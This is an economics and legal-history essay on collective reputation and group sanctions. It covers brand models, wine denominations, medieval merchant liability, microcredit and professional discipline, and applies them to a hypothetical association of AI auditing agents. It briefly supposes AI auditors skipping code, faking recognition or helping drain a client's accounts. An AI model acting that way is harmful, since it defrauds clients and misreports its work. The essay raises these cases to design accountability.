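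In one model, some firms are capable of good work if they invest in it, and others are not. Buyers see how each firm or brand performed in one period and decide what to pay in the next. In the model's numerical example, 10 firms are capable and 30 are not. Investing costs 0.14 and raises a capable firm's chance of making a good product from 40 to 95 percent. A firm on its own would gain only about 0.12, so it doesn't invest. In a brand of two to five capable firms, the gain exceeds 0.14 and they all invest, even though nobody checks whether they do. The incentive is strongest in a brand of three, where investing is worth 0.19 to each member.

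In a brand with more than five members, a member does better by free riding than by investing. If everyone in a brand of three invests, failures are rare, so a single one makes buyers seriously doubt the brand. In a brand of forty, buyers would expect about two failures per period even if everyone invested, so one more would hardly surprise them.

If the brand can monitor who invests and expel those who don't, members cannot free ride, and their incentive to invest keeps growing with the size of the brand. A large brand can still work without monitoring in the special case where investment guarantees a good product, because a single failure then proves to buyers that something is wrong, however many members there are. The benefit also depends heavily on who is admitted. In this model, the brand's founder can recognise capable firms, though buyers cannot, and admits only those. An association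 that let in anyone who paid the fee would offer buyers much less assurance.

Some evidence supports the model. Fishman and colleagues cite an experiment by Huck and Lünser in which more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when they knew only the record of the seller they were dealing with. Average quality fell as the number of sellers grew. Fishman and colleagues also cite Stanton and Thomas, who found that employers hiring online paid inexperienced workers more if they belonged to a group with a shared name. A new auditing agent would be in a similar position to these workers, though the employers may have been right that the groups chose better workers. Jin and Leslie found both effects in restaurants. Chain restaurants tended to be cleaner than independent ones, but within a chain, franchisees took less care over hygiene than company-owned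 restaurants did.

### A reputation can be too good or too bad to work for

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) identifies another advantage of sharing a name, one that does not depend on giving buyers more information. A firm may stop trying when its reputation is so good that another success would add little, or so bad that one success would not rescue it. If two firms share a name and buyers cannot tell them apart, the name is less likely to reach either extreme, so the next result continues to matter.

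In their model, buyers remember only the last two results, and a competent firm decides in each period whether to pay for quality. One of the two kinds of work they study requires rare expertise, so a single success proves the firm competent. A lone firm that has just succeeded can then stop paying for quality for a period and lose little. If it shares a name with another firm, buyers are still unsure about its partner, so another success is worth having. A shared name helps here if buyers already think well of most firms in the business.

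In other work, the firm mainly has to avoid mistakes, and a single failure proves it incompetent. A lone firm that has just failed may stop trying for a while. If it shares a name with a partner, buyers can't tell which of them failed, so a success can still restore some confidence. In this kind of work, a shared name helps if buyers start with a low opinion of the firms. Routine security checks may be an example, if competent auditors hardly ever miss well-known faults.

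Both results require firms to care little about the future. Neeman and colleagues prove the advantage for expert work when the discount factor is at most one third, and for avoiding mistakes the limit is always below one half. More patient firms are too tempted to rely on their partner's future efforts, or their own, to repair the shared reputation. Agents that do many small jobs are patient in this sense, so the model may apply to rare decisions, such as whether an operator should rebuild its agent around better tools, but not to how carefully the agent does each job.

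*Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) argues that free riding can be useful in markets where only good news comes out. Wine critics, for example, recommend the bottles they like and ignore most of the others, and universities announce who graduated but not who dropped out. Buyers pay the full price for a product that an expert has recognised as good, and otherwise pay according to the seller's reputation. A seller with a high reputation would get nearly the full price anyway, so it has little reason to make an effort. Free riders lower the group's shared reputation, so the more efficient members have more to gain from getting their own work recognised.

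As a simple case, suppose that a good product is worth 1, that the cost of making one is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across producers, and that experts recognise two thirds of good products. If buyers know each producer individually, including its costs, 45 percent of products are good, and the value of the products minus their cost is 0.33 per producer. If all producers share one name, only the half with the lowest costs make good products. That figure then rises to 0.375, because more products are good and the producers with the lowest costs make all the good ones.

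But the shared name would not last, because every producer in this example who does good work would earn more alone. The most efficient one would get 1 by itself but only 0.75 in the group, while those who do no good work would get 0.25 each. The best producers would leave, which would lower the reputation of those who remain, and the next best would then leave too.

Fleckinger and colleagues suggest a fee and a bonus to hold the group together. In the example, each member would pay 1 to join and receive 1.5 whenever an expert recognised its work. Good work would then be in every member's interest, the fees would exactly cover the bonuses, and nobody would want to leave. But the fee equals the entire value of a good product, so a small operator might not be able to afford it. Members would also have an extra reason to fake recognition, and agents can already acquire praise cheaply in the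 ERC-8004 registries.

The most important difference between this model and Tirole's may be whether good or bad news comes out. A better reputation encourages members to be honest when only misconduct comes to light, because they have more to lose, but it makes them lazy when only good work does. Security audits mostly produce bad news, because clients hear about faults that an auditor missed but rarely about a thorough search that found nothing. A low group reputation is therefore more likely to discourage careful auditing, and so stay low, than to motivate auditors to improve it.

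### Members who can see one another's work

None of these arguments for sharing a name gives members a reason to watch each other. Saak (2011), in *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation*, assumes that customers have only unreliable information about quality but that each firm sees exactly how hard its neighbours work. He shows that firms may then profit more under a shared name than under separate ones, because keeping customers' trust costs them less.

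*Not a Free Ride*, a plain-language account for the International Food Policy Research Institute, describes two threats that keep members in line. If customers' trust falls below a certain level, the brand loses its reputation for good. If one firm shirks, the firms that notice can shirk in return. Both threats work better when members care about the long term, since a firm that expects to leave soon can take the gain from shirking and avoid most of the punishment.

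Saak lists four conditions under which a larger group is best: members trade often and news about them spreads quickly; the gain from shirking is small compared with the extra price that good quality earns; customers have fairly accurate information about quality; and members can see the work of many others in the group, not only their nearest neighbours.

AI agents could meet some of these conditions more easily than farmers can. They trade often, and an association could require members to keep logs open to all other members, so that they could all monitor one another as neighbours do. The gain from cheating is harder to limit, because an auditor could make a lot of money by helping to empty a client's accounts. Retaliating by shirking would also suit auditors poorly, because it would punish a careless auditor by leaving other clients' programs unsafe. Fines or expulsion would do less harm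 to outsiders.

Saak finds that threats among neighbours work only when members value the future, while Neeman and colleagues find that an unclear shared record helps only when members mostly don't. Agents that do many jobs in quick succession are in effect patient, so mutual monitoring is the better reason for them to form a group.

Saak also found that forcing firms to make their products traceable lowers their incentive to provide quality, which seems to contradict Winfree and McCluskey. The results probably differ because of whether members can see one another's work. If they can't, tracing a bad product is the only way to make its maker bear the loss. If they can, tracing may weaken the shared loss that gives other members a reason to object. An auditors' association would have to choose how to divide the loss from a bad audit between the auditor and the other members.

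### Thirty years of Italian wine

Wine regions are among the best places to test these ideas, since many small producers share a name and guides publish ratings of their wines. Castriota, Frumento and Suppressa (2024), in *Identifying the collective reputation premium*, compared wines from neighbouring parts of Piedmont, Italy, all made entirely from Nebbiolo grapes. After adjusting for each wine's age and tasting score and its producer's size and reputation, they found that the Barolo name added about 57 percent to the price, compared with the more general Langhe name. Barbaresco added about 46 percent and Nebbiolo d'Alba nothing measurable, while wines sold as Roero cost about 22 percent less.

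Producers in the Barolo area can use either the Barolo or the Langhe name, and they may well save Barolo, the better-known one, for their best grapes. A tasting score would capture only part of that difference in quality, so 57 percent may be too high. The contrast between the names still matters for Tirole's point about expulsion, because losing the Barolo name would be a serious punishment, while a producer expelled from Roero might even be able to charge more.

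An earlier study by Stefano Castriota and Marco Delmastro looked at how such names gain or lose reputation. According to *The Economics of Collective Reputation* (2016), a student's summary of their article, they measured reputation by the one to four stars that Hugh Johnson's wine guide gives each denomination, a group of producers entitled to the same regional name. They kept 723 of the 1,424 Italian wines in their database. They examined the denominations in 2008 in detail, then followed them over the thirty years from 1978.

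Reputation rose with the size of the denomination up to a peak and then fell. Fishman and colleagues predict this pattern because buyers can judge a larger group more easily, but a group that grows too large can't prevent free riding. They also cite an earlier version of the wine research that separates the two effects. Denominations had better reputations if they made more bottles with the same number of producers, and worse ones if they had more producers for the same number of bottles. A group can therefore become better known by having its existing members do more work, without admitting new ones.

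Denominations that had behaved badly were also more likely to keep a bad reputation, as in Tirole's and Levin's models. But poor soil also lasts for decades, and a critic may be slow to revise an old opinion, so this is weaker evidence for the models than it seems. Older denominations had better reputations, which could mean that trust accumulates or simply that the best land received a denomination first.

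Minimum quality standards, together with effective enforcement, were among the strongest influences on reputation. Ambitious producers may be more willing to adopt strict standards, so the standards may not explain the whole effect. DOCG, the highest official label in the Italian system, was associated with a better reputation when the analysis left out the quality standards, but made no measurable difference once the standards were included.

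## What happens when a whole group pays for one member's wrong?

When one grower sells poor wine under a regional name, the other growers lose a little of their reputation. A collective sanction is more direct, because somebody deliberately penalises the whole group for what one member did. Merchants in much of Europe traded under this threat in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The economic historian Avner Greif reconstructs their arrangement, which he calls the community responsibility system, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*.

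### A loan to a stranger

Suppose a merchant from Pisa borrows money in Florence, goes home and doesn't repay it. No court has power over both cities. The lender had never met him before the loan and doesn't expect to meet him again, but knows he is from Pisa.

The lender complains to the court in Florence. He can show the debt contract, which a borrower would normally have taken back after repaying. If the court believes him, it impounds the goods of every Pisan merchant in the city and asks Pisa for compensation. The court in Pisa then investigates for itself. If it agrees that the debt is unpaid, it fines the borrower and sends the money to Florence, where the court pays the lender and releases the goods. If Pisa refuses, its merchants lose their goods in Florence, and trade between the cities stops.

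In Greif's model, nobody would lend to strangers if the towns played no part. A merchant on his last trading journey has no future business to lose, so he would keep the money, and a cheated lender would gain nothing by warning others. When the towns are involved, the merchant's neighbours have a reason to make him pay because they still want to trade in Florence, and the lender has a reason to complain because he gets his money back.

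There were no reliable identity papers, so all this depended on knowing where a stranger came from. Merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts. Changing towns was slow and expensive. To become a citizen, a newcomer had to wait three years in Genoa or pay taxes for at least ten in Venice. Changing identity was therefore much harder for a merchant than getting a new name is for the operator of an AI agent.

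Greif finds evidence of the system in many legal records. By 1256, cities with 65 percent of England's urban population had charters that allowed them to impound goods in this way. Of the 44 commercial treaties that survive from Florence before 1300, 33 mention the system. In 1155, university students in Bologna asked the authorities not to seize their property over other people's debts.

### When would a court convict its own citizen?

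Local merchants controlled these courts, which had no particular wish to be fair to foreigners. In Greif's model, a court simply adds up the gains and losses of its living citizens. It compensates a foreign lender if

value of future trade + goods within the other town's reach ≥ claim + cost of the dispute

Suppose the claim is 40, the complaint and the two inquiries cost 5, and an embargo would cost Pisa's merchants 500, including the goods already impounded. Paying costs Pisa 45 and refusing costs it 500, so its court convicts the borrower and recovers the 45 from him. He ends up worse off than if he had repaid, so he has no reason to cheat. If the embargo would cost only 30, the court would protect him. Florentines would expect this and wouldn't lend to Pisans.

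A town might also be tempted to let its citizens default if many of them could do so together. Twenty Pisans who each owed 40 would owe 800 in total, more than the embargo would cost. Greif notes that future trade must be worth more than all the claims combined for the embargo to deter them. An association of auditors would face the same temptation if the client money its members could access was worth more than their future fees.

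Florence has to value future trade too. If the Pisan goods in the city were worth more than future trade with Pisa, the Florentine court would do best to keep them, whether or not anybody had cheated. Whoever held deposits from an association of AI agents would need a similar reason not to seize the deposits on a pretext.

Two honest courts could also disagree about the facts. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice told the court in Florence that the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her request for retaliation. Greif argues that the system depended on such conflicts. Florentines would invent debts if Pisa paid whenever Florence complained, and Pisans would stop paying if Florence gave up whenever Pisa denied a debt. A temporary halt in trade made lying costly for either side, and trade later resumed even if nobody had paid in full.

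### Why the towns gave it up

The system helped trade grow, but this growth undermined it because the citizens of larger towns no longer all knew one another, and people could more easily lie about where they came from. In 1275, a court at the fair of St Ives in England held some merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry. The merchants argued that he had never belonged to their community. Thomas then appeared at the fair, said that he was from Leicester, and sued the people who had accused him. English creditors were already looking for other kinds of security. They registered one debt in the royal chancery rolls in 1257 and 43 in 1271.

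More trade also brought more disputes, and some merchants bore much more of the cost than others. The richest could borrow on their own reputation and property, so they hardly needed the town's guarantee, but they had the most goods abroad for other towns to seize. After merchants like these took control of Florence, they began negotiating to leave the system. In 1279, Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities in several Italian regions agreed to abolish it. London's merchants had secured better terms in the 1130s, gaining an exemption while keeping the right to impound other people's goods.

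An association of AI agents could lose its best members for the same reason. Operators with the strongest individual records would gain least from the group's guarantee and might have the most money at stake in it. Fleckinger and colleagues similarly found that the best producers had reason to abandon shared names.

The English Crown officially ended collective liability for debt in 1275. Eight years later, it admitted in another statute that merchants had become poor because they had no quick legal way to recover debts. Individual liability took a long time to work well, and in the 1360s the mayor of London was still writing letters that relied on the threat of collective liability. Germany had no central ruler strong enough to provide an alternative, so creditors hired feudal lords with private armies to make towns pay. Nuremberg was involved in at least 200 such feuds between 1404 and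 1438.

### Did merchants really depend on it?

Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, dispute one of Greif's main examples. The fairs of Champagne were the centre of European trade from about 1180 to 1300, and Greif argued that visiting merchants there answered to their own communities. Ogilvie and Carus reply that the counts of Champagne ran courts for all comers, appointed wardens to judge disputes at the fairs, and protected merchants on the road. No group of merchants had its own judges at the fairs for the first 60 years. The fairs flourished for 80 years with no recorded collective reprisals. When reprisals began, after about 1260, public courts imposed them.

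Greif's own evidence of collective exclusion from the fairs starts with regulations of 1260, so the two sides disagree less about when reprisals happened than about why the fairs grew. On that question Ogilvie and Carus have the better case, since reprisals can hardly explain the eighty years of growth before them. Their evidence from Champagne doesn't explain away the English charters or the Florentine treaties. But in both accounts, officials who could seize property enforced the sanctions. An association of AI agents would likewise need deposits or contracts that somebody can enforce.

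Greif's earlier work on the Maghribi traders set off a more heated argument. The Maghribis were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean who sent goods to agents in distant ports. Greif argued that an agent who cheated one Maghribi merchant would lose the business of them all. This is ostracism inside a group, so it bears on whether members will punish one another, not on whether outsiders should punish the group.

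Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, concluded that none of Greif's examples showed such a coalition at work. They argued that the Maghribis combined reputation with lawsuits, much as European merchants did. Greif (2012) replied in *The Maghribi traders* that he had never denied the Maghribis used courts. In all the secondary sources his critics cited, he counted only four legal disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts.

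One disputed case concerns Abun ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie thought that his accusers had taken him to court, in which case the loss of his reputation would have supplemented the law. Greif replied that the word they read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered.

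Both sides cite the historian Jessica Goldberg. She found that Abun's fellow merchants were ashamed to be seen reading his letters, and that he later cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. But Ogilvie and Carus report that in hundreds of commercial documents she found no case of ostracism, even after a serious accusation had spread. The letters show that a bad name could hurt a trader, but they are weak evidence that a closed group routinely expelled cheats. Abun's case also shows that informal punishment can persist after someone has been cleared, so an accountable group would need a way to reverse a mistaken sanction.

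### Small deals and large ones

Masten and Prüfer (2013), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, model when a group is more useful than a court. In their model, traders meet unfamiliar partners, and news of cheating is more likely to reach people who resemble the cheat in skills, location or other ways. A community can punish a cheat only by refusing to trade, so community enforcement works best for fairly low-value deals. A court can impose larger penalties, but small claims aren't worth the cost of suing.

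A simplified example shows how courts and community penalties work together. Suppose that a cheat gains the whole sum in dispute, that a lawsuit costs each side 10, and that a court makes a guilty defendant repay the sum 95 percent of the time. Nobody would sue over less than about 10.5. Above 200, cheating would pay even if the victim sued, because the 5 percent chance of keeping the money is worth more than the cheat's legal costs. Without a court, a community that can withhold business worth 60 would deter cheating for sums up to 60. With both penalties, cheating wouldn't pay for any sum up to 1,400.

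But courts also weaken communities. If traders know that a court will protect them, some will deal with a person who has cheated before, so a bad reputation does that person less harm. If this cut the community's penalty from 60 to 30, the limit in the example would fall from 1,400 to 800. Masten and Prüfer suggest that state courts replaced merchants' own courts partly because safer and cheaper shipping changed which goods were worth trading over long distances, which in turn changed the size of the typical deal.

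The payments that Xiong and colleagues traced were tiny, which suggests that most deals between AI agents are still far too small to sue over. Groups could be most useful for these deals. For a large security audit, however, an association that could only expel a careless auditor would give the client little protection unless the client could also turn to a court or a compensation fund.

### Who can find the culprit most cheaply?

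In "Collective Sanctions" (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that an outside authority may sensibly punish a group even if it doesn't think every member is to blame. His reason, quoted in Chapkovski's *Strike one hundred to educate one* (2021), is that members are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals". The threat of a sanction gives them a motive to do so.

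Suppose it costs a client $50 to find out whether an auditor skipped half the code, but costs another member of the auditor's association only $5. If the client can penalise the whole association, it can leave the checking to the members, and each check costs $45 less. The argument is weaker if members can't see one another's work or can't correct or expel anyone. It wouldn't justify penalising all agents built on the same model, because their operators may have nothing else in common, and so no way to check or correct one another.

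Members who know about misconduct may also prefer to hide it. Dillbary's *The Case Against Collective Liability* (2021) argues that group liability can weaken members' incentive to monitor and can reward them for keeping quiet or lying about the culprit. Suppose five auditors work on a project and one of them causes a loss of 100. If nobody identifies the culprit, each pays 20. If the others name it, it pays the full 100 and loses its membership, which is worth another 50. The culprit could secretly refund the other four their 20 each and, including its own share, lose 100 instead of 150.

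Signed audit reports would make it harder to hide who did the work, but not to hide that the work was bad. A member who noticed a fault that a colleague had missed might say nothing and hope the client never found it. A lower penalty for faults the association itself reports would reduce this temptation.

Chapkovski tested collective sanctions in a laboratory. Volunteers played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project, and a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group's contributions. Under individual sanctions, any member caught giving 10 tokens or fewer lost money. Under collective sanctions, all three lost money if the check found that any of them had given that little. In some versions, the players could also pay to punish one another.

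The collective sanctions didn't increase cooperation overall. When players could punish one another, which is where Levinson's argument should work best, they cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones. Most of them thought the collective sanctions were unfair. But players the computer caught under collective sanctions tended to contribute more in the next round, while those caught under individual sanctions tended to contribute less.

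The players didn't choose their partners, couldn't expel anyone and didn't know who the others were, so the experiment leaves out much of what an accountable group would do. But it does suggest that a shared penalty is not enough on its own, even when members can punish one another. An earlier experiment by Dickson, which Chapkovski describes, let one member of each group punish the others collectively. Cooperation rose slightly and briefly if that member gained from the others' contributions, and fell if the member's interests were opposed to theirs.

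### Policing at home or retaliation abroad

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), Fearon and Laitin asked why ethnic groups mostly live in peace although their members often have disputes. In their model, people are matched at random with partners from their own group or another one, and the groups can cooperate in two ways.

One way to deter cheating between groups is fear of a spiral of retaliation. If a member of one group cheats a member of the other, the victim's group retaliates against everyone in the cheat's group, who retaliate in turn. People behave well because they expect a small quarrel to turn into a large one. The other way is for each group to police its own members. The victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the culprit's group to punish the culprit, and relations between everyone else continue as before.

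Retaliation against whole groups and policing both keep the peace if nobody ever makes a mistake. But if one deal in 1,000 goes wrong by accident, and every such accident sets off a spiral of retaliation, two groups that make 200 deals a month would start a conflict in about 18 percent of months. At 2,000 deals a month, they would start one in about 86 percent. Under policing, the same accidents lead only to a few individual penalties. AI agents could make 2,000 deals in an hour, so automatic retaliation against whole groups would soon stop their trade.

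The medieval towns relied on both. Pisa punished its own debtor because Florence would otherwise retaliate against all Pisans. Retaliation was useful mainly as a threat, and the towns gradually made it milder. By the early fourteenth century, Florence normally gave foreign merchants a month to leave with their goods before it began to confiscate. Greif's model suggests that the towns could do this because trade had grown enough for the prospect of losing future business to be a sufficient threat, even without confiscation.

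### Borrowers who guaranteed one another's loans

Microcredit has produced some of the best field evidence on joint liability, in which group members must cover one another's unpaid debts. Lenders such as the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made small loans to groups of poor borrowers on these terms. The borrowers knew one another far better than the bank knew them, so they should have been good at choosing reliable partners and pressing those who fell behind to pay.

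Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested group liability with a bank in the Philippines, in *Group versus Individual Liability* (2014). Their first trial covered 169 lending centres whose members already guaranteed one another's loans. The bank removed the guarantee in about half of the centres, chosen at random, but kept the weekly meetings. Over three years, default did not increase in those centres, and they grew larger.

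Members of these centres had chosen one another under joint liability, so the benefits of careful selection might have outlasted the guarantee. The second trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning new areas to one kind of loan or the other. Default rates again did not differ after two years, although the bank set up fewer groups where borrowers were liable only for themselves.

Orazio Attanasio and colleagues got a more favourable result in *The Impacts of Microfinance* (2015), a trial in 40 Mongolian villages. Women could apply for joint-liability loans in 15 villages and for individual loans in another 15, and the other 10 had neither. Joint liability didn't improve repayment here either. But the offer of group loans led more women to run businesses and raised household food consumption, while individual loans had no clear effect on either. Perhaps group members encouraged one another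 to invest the money instead of spending it.

These trials are evidence against the idea that shared liability by itself makes people keep their promises. They are weaker evidence against Levinson's argument about information, because a bank can see at once who has missed a payment. A client often can't tell that an audit was careless, so members' knowledge would be more useful in auditing. The Philippine result also suggests that regular meetings and a lender's own follow-up may account for much of the repayment that people credit to joint liability. An association of auditors might get most of the benefit by inspecting its members' work, and need only a modest shared penalty to ensure that it keeps inspecting.

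### Is it fair to the innocent members?

A member who has done honest work may still be held liable for another member's misconduct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that the philosopher Joel Feinberg classed this as vicarious liability. It describes clans in harsh regions that accept such liability because their members depend on one another to survive. Competing auditors don't depend on one another in this way. In reply to Levinson, *Collective sanctions widely realized* quotes the law professor George Fletcher, who objects that even a group's guilt doesn't by itself justify punishing the group.

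Dillbary and Miceli, in *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023), add that authorities who use collective sanctions often act out of self-interest or bigotry. This is a particular danger when outsiders decide who belongs. A marketplace that shut out every agent from one country because a few had cheated would punish operators who never agreed to answer for one another and couldn't have stopped the cheats.

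The most natural reply is that members would have consented. A medieval merchant was liable for his neighbours' debts whether he liked it or not, but an operator could read an association's rules and decide whether to join. An operator that agreed to share the losses in return for the benefits of the association's name would have much less to complain about. This reply is weaker if clients refuse to hire anyone outside the association, because an operator that has to join to make a living hasn't really had a choice.

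A right to leave would partly protect members from new rules or reckless colleagues. But if members could leave without paying for past wrongs, many would go as soon as they heard of a bad audit, leaving nobody to compensate the victim. The association could keep part of a departing member's deposit until there had been time to discover earlier faults, though this would be hardest on small operators.

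The culprit can also repay the others. The charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth required a defaulter to compensate any fellow townsman whose goods another town had impounded because of him. If he didn't, he lost his property and the town expelled him. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor from their own funds and then demanded double the amount from the debtor. Under such rules, innocent members lose money only temporarily, unless the culprit is bankrupt or has disappeared. In those cases, their payment is more like an insurance premium than a punishment, and the association needn't treat them as wrongdoers.

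A cap would limit how much any innocent member could lose, but it shouldn't be so low that the group has no reason to prevent wrongs. In an association of forty, suppose the thirty-nine innocent members each pay at most 2 towards the damage from a bad audit, or 78 in all. Regular inspections cost 4 a period and reduce the chance of a bad audit by ten percentage points. They save the innocent members a total of 7.8 a period on average, so the association gains by paying for them out of its dues, although no member would gain by paying for them alone. With a cap of 1, the saving would be only 3.9, and the members would be better off without inspections.

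## Do professions and industries punish their own members?

Lawyers, stockbrokers, chemical companies and nuclear operators have had organisations that discipline their members. These self-regulatory organisations have much of what an association of auditing agents would need, including written rules, a complaints office and usually the power to expel. They vary widely in how much they use these powers. Nuclear operators police one another closely, while the American chemical industry ran a safety and pollution code for years without expelling anyone. Law and finance fall in between.

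### From complaint to disbarment

Each American state licenses and disciplines its own lawyers. In California, a public agency called the State Bar does this. When a client complains, the Bar's staff first decide whether the facts alleged would amount to misconduct if they were true. If so, investigators collect bank records and letters, and prosecutors may file charges in the State Bar Court, which has its own judges. That court can recommend suspension or disbarment, and the California Supreme Court makes the final decision.

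Most complaints against lawyers never reach a formal investigation. Massachusetts processed 3,773 in 2025 and referred about 5 percent, according to *After the Complaint*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Some complaints come from clients who don't understand what their lawyer is telling them, and the staff who answer the phone can explain it.

Washington State disciplined 50 lawyers in 2024. The penalties, from mildest to harshest, are admonition, reprimand, suspension and disbarment, and all of them leave a permanent public record (Washington State Bar News, 2025, *2024 Snapshot*). A committee can also send a private letter of advice, and a lawyer accused of something minor can sometimes avoid discipline by completing an agreed programme.

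National figures on lawyer discipline are harder to find. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* gives the American Bar Association's count for 2018, and the State Bar of California publishes its own count each year.

| | Complaints | Lawyers disciplined | Disciplined per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 83,073 | 2,872 | 3.5 |
| California, year to June 2024 | 18,156 | 186 | 1.0 |
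| California, year to June 2025 | 21,205 | 138 | 0.7 |

The last column is only a rough guide. California's complaints include some about people who practised law without a licence, one lawyer can receive many complaints, and cases often end in a later year than they began. The national figure counts only public discipline. Still, complaints in California rose 17 percent in a year while the number of lawyers disciplined fell 26 percent.

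Disbarment is rare. The State Bar of California's *Discipline Statistics* reports that in the 2023 fiscal year it opened over 17,000 cases, filed charges against 154 lawyers and recommended disbarring 76. The Pennsylvania Disciplinary Board recorded 14 disbarments in 2025 among the state's more than 72,000 registered lawyers.

The process is also slow. Cases filed in the State Bar Court took an average of 757 days in the year to June 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *2025 Annual Discipline Report*, and the average had been rising for six years. An AI agent that did a hundred jobs a day would finish more than 75,000 in that time. An association of agents would need the power to suspend a member while it investigated, and a way to compensate the member for lost business if it turned out to be innocent.

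None of these figures shows that the bar is too lenient, because discipline would also be rare if most lawyers were honest, or if the threat of disbarment kept them honest. A better test is what happened when the complaints were true.

### Who pays the cheated client?

Disbarring a lawyer who steals from clients doesn't return the money, so American states have client protection funds, which lawyers finance, usually through an annual fee. California's fund repays up to $100,000 for each theft or similar act of dishonesty. In the 2023 fiscal year it paid nearly $3.7 million to at least 325 victims, an average of at most about $11,400 each. The fund then tries to recover the money from the lawyer.

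This is a mild form of joint liability, because honest lawyers pay for dishonest ones. But California has 278,430 licensed lawyers, so a theft of $100,000 costs each of them about 36 cents, which is too little to make anyone investigate a colleague. In an association of forty auditors, the same theft would cost each of the other thirty-nine about $2,560, which might be enough to make them ask questions. The California fund compensates victims well, but it can't do much to make lawyers watch one another.

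These funds generally don't cover careless work. A client whose lawyer missed a deadline has to sue for malpractice. A fund that worked the same way would repay the payments company if its auditor stole from it, but not if the auditor skipped half the code. Covering negligence would cost more, and someone would have to decide whether the auditor missed each fault through carelessness or bad luck.

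### Two hundred complaints about one lawyer

Thomas Girardi was among California's best-known trial lawyers and worked on the pollution case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*. Another law firm that had worked with him on a case over the 2018 Lion Air crash went to court because at least $2 million was missing from settlements for victims' families. In December 2020 a federal judge in Chicago froze his assets. The California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022. Two years later a federal jury convicted him of defrauding his clients, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

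In November 2022 the State Bar disclosed that it had opened 205 complaints against Girardi over four decades, many of them about clients' money. It had never publicly disciplined him before the scandal broke. In March 2023 it published an investigation by an outside law firm, Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg, which described how Girardi had cultivated people inside the agency with gifts, meals and other favours. Some of the staff who closed complaints against him had ties to him.

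The discipline system had problems besides corruption. The California State Auditor examined it in 2022 and described another lawyer who had received 165 complaints in seven years and still had an active licence. In a different case, the State Bar had closed several complaints that a lawyer was withholding settlement money. When it finally looked at the bank records, it found that the lawyer had taken nearly $41,000 from clients.

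A large number of complaints doesn't prove guilt, since a lawyer with thousands of clients will always have some unhappy ones, but a pattern of complaints should have prompted the State Bar to examine the lawyer's accounts. It often didn't, because it judged each complaint separately and accepted the lawyer's explanation without checking it. An association of AI agents could link complaints automatically, but it would still need someone with the authority to inspect the accounts of a successful member, who would probably be paying a large share of its dues.

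The reforms tried to make the State Bar less dependent on complaints. Since 2023, California lawyers have had to register the accounts in which they hold clients' money and confirm each year that they follow the rules. They must also report certain kinds of serious misconduct by other lawyers, which most states already required. The audit had called for independent oversight and more help for people who complain, and the State Bar responded by funding a separate liaison office. That office handled 1,794 inquiries in 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *2025 PTL Annual Report*. It's too early to judge the reforms by their results, but they haven't yet led to more discipline.

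### England separates the regulator from the profession

For most of Girardi's career, the State Bar both served lawyers' professional interests and disciplined them. In 2018 California moved the Bar's professional sections into a separate voluntary association. England and Wales had gone further a decade earlier. The Law Society used to lobby for solicitors, write their rules and handle complaints against them, and clients could reasonably doubt that it would do all three equally well. In 2004 a government-commissioned review by Sir David Clementi recommended separating these jobs, and Parliament did so in the Legal Services Act 2007.

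The Law Society now represents solicitors, while the Solicitors Regulation Authority writes the rules and investigates breaches. An independent tribunal decides whether to strike a solicitor off. Clients can complain about poor service to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order compensation. The Legal Services Board oversees the regulators and can give a failing one directions or fine it. The board's chair and most of its members must be non-lawyers.

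This structure removes an obvious conflict of interest, but a separate regulator can still miss problems. In October 2023 the Solicitors Regulation Authority closed the law firm Axiom Ince, where about £60 million of clients' money was missing. A review for the Legal Services Board concluded a year later that the authority had not acted effectively, and the board began enforcement action against it. Individual solicitors' annual payments to their compensation fund also rose from £30 to £90.

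The auditors' association could fairly easily adopt the basic idea that the people who recruit members and collect their dues shouldn't decide complaints against them. Creating something like the Legal Services Board would be harder, because only a government, or clients with a lot of bargaining power, could give an outside body authority over the association.

### Fired by one firm, hired by another

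The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA publishes each broker's disciplinary history, and anyone can look it up for free. Brokers therefore have a permanent identity and a public record, which many people would like AI agents to have too.

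Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, such as recommending unsuitable investments or trading without permission. Roughly half of these advisers left their firms within a year of being caught, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. In total, about 72 percent of offenders stayed in the industry, most of them at the same firm.

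Individual firms punished advisers for misconduct, but other firms undid part of the punishment by hiring them. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct already, and misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly or less educated people. Egan and his co-authors suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't check an adviser's record, while others compete for customers who do.

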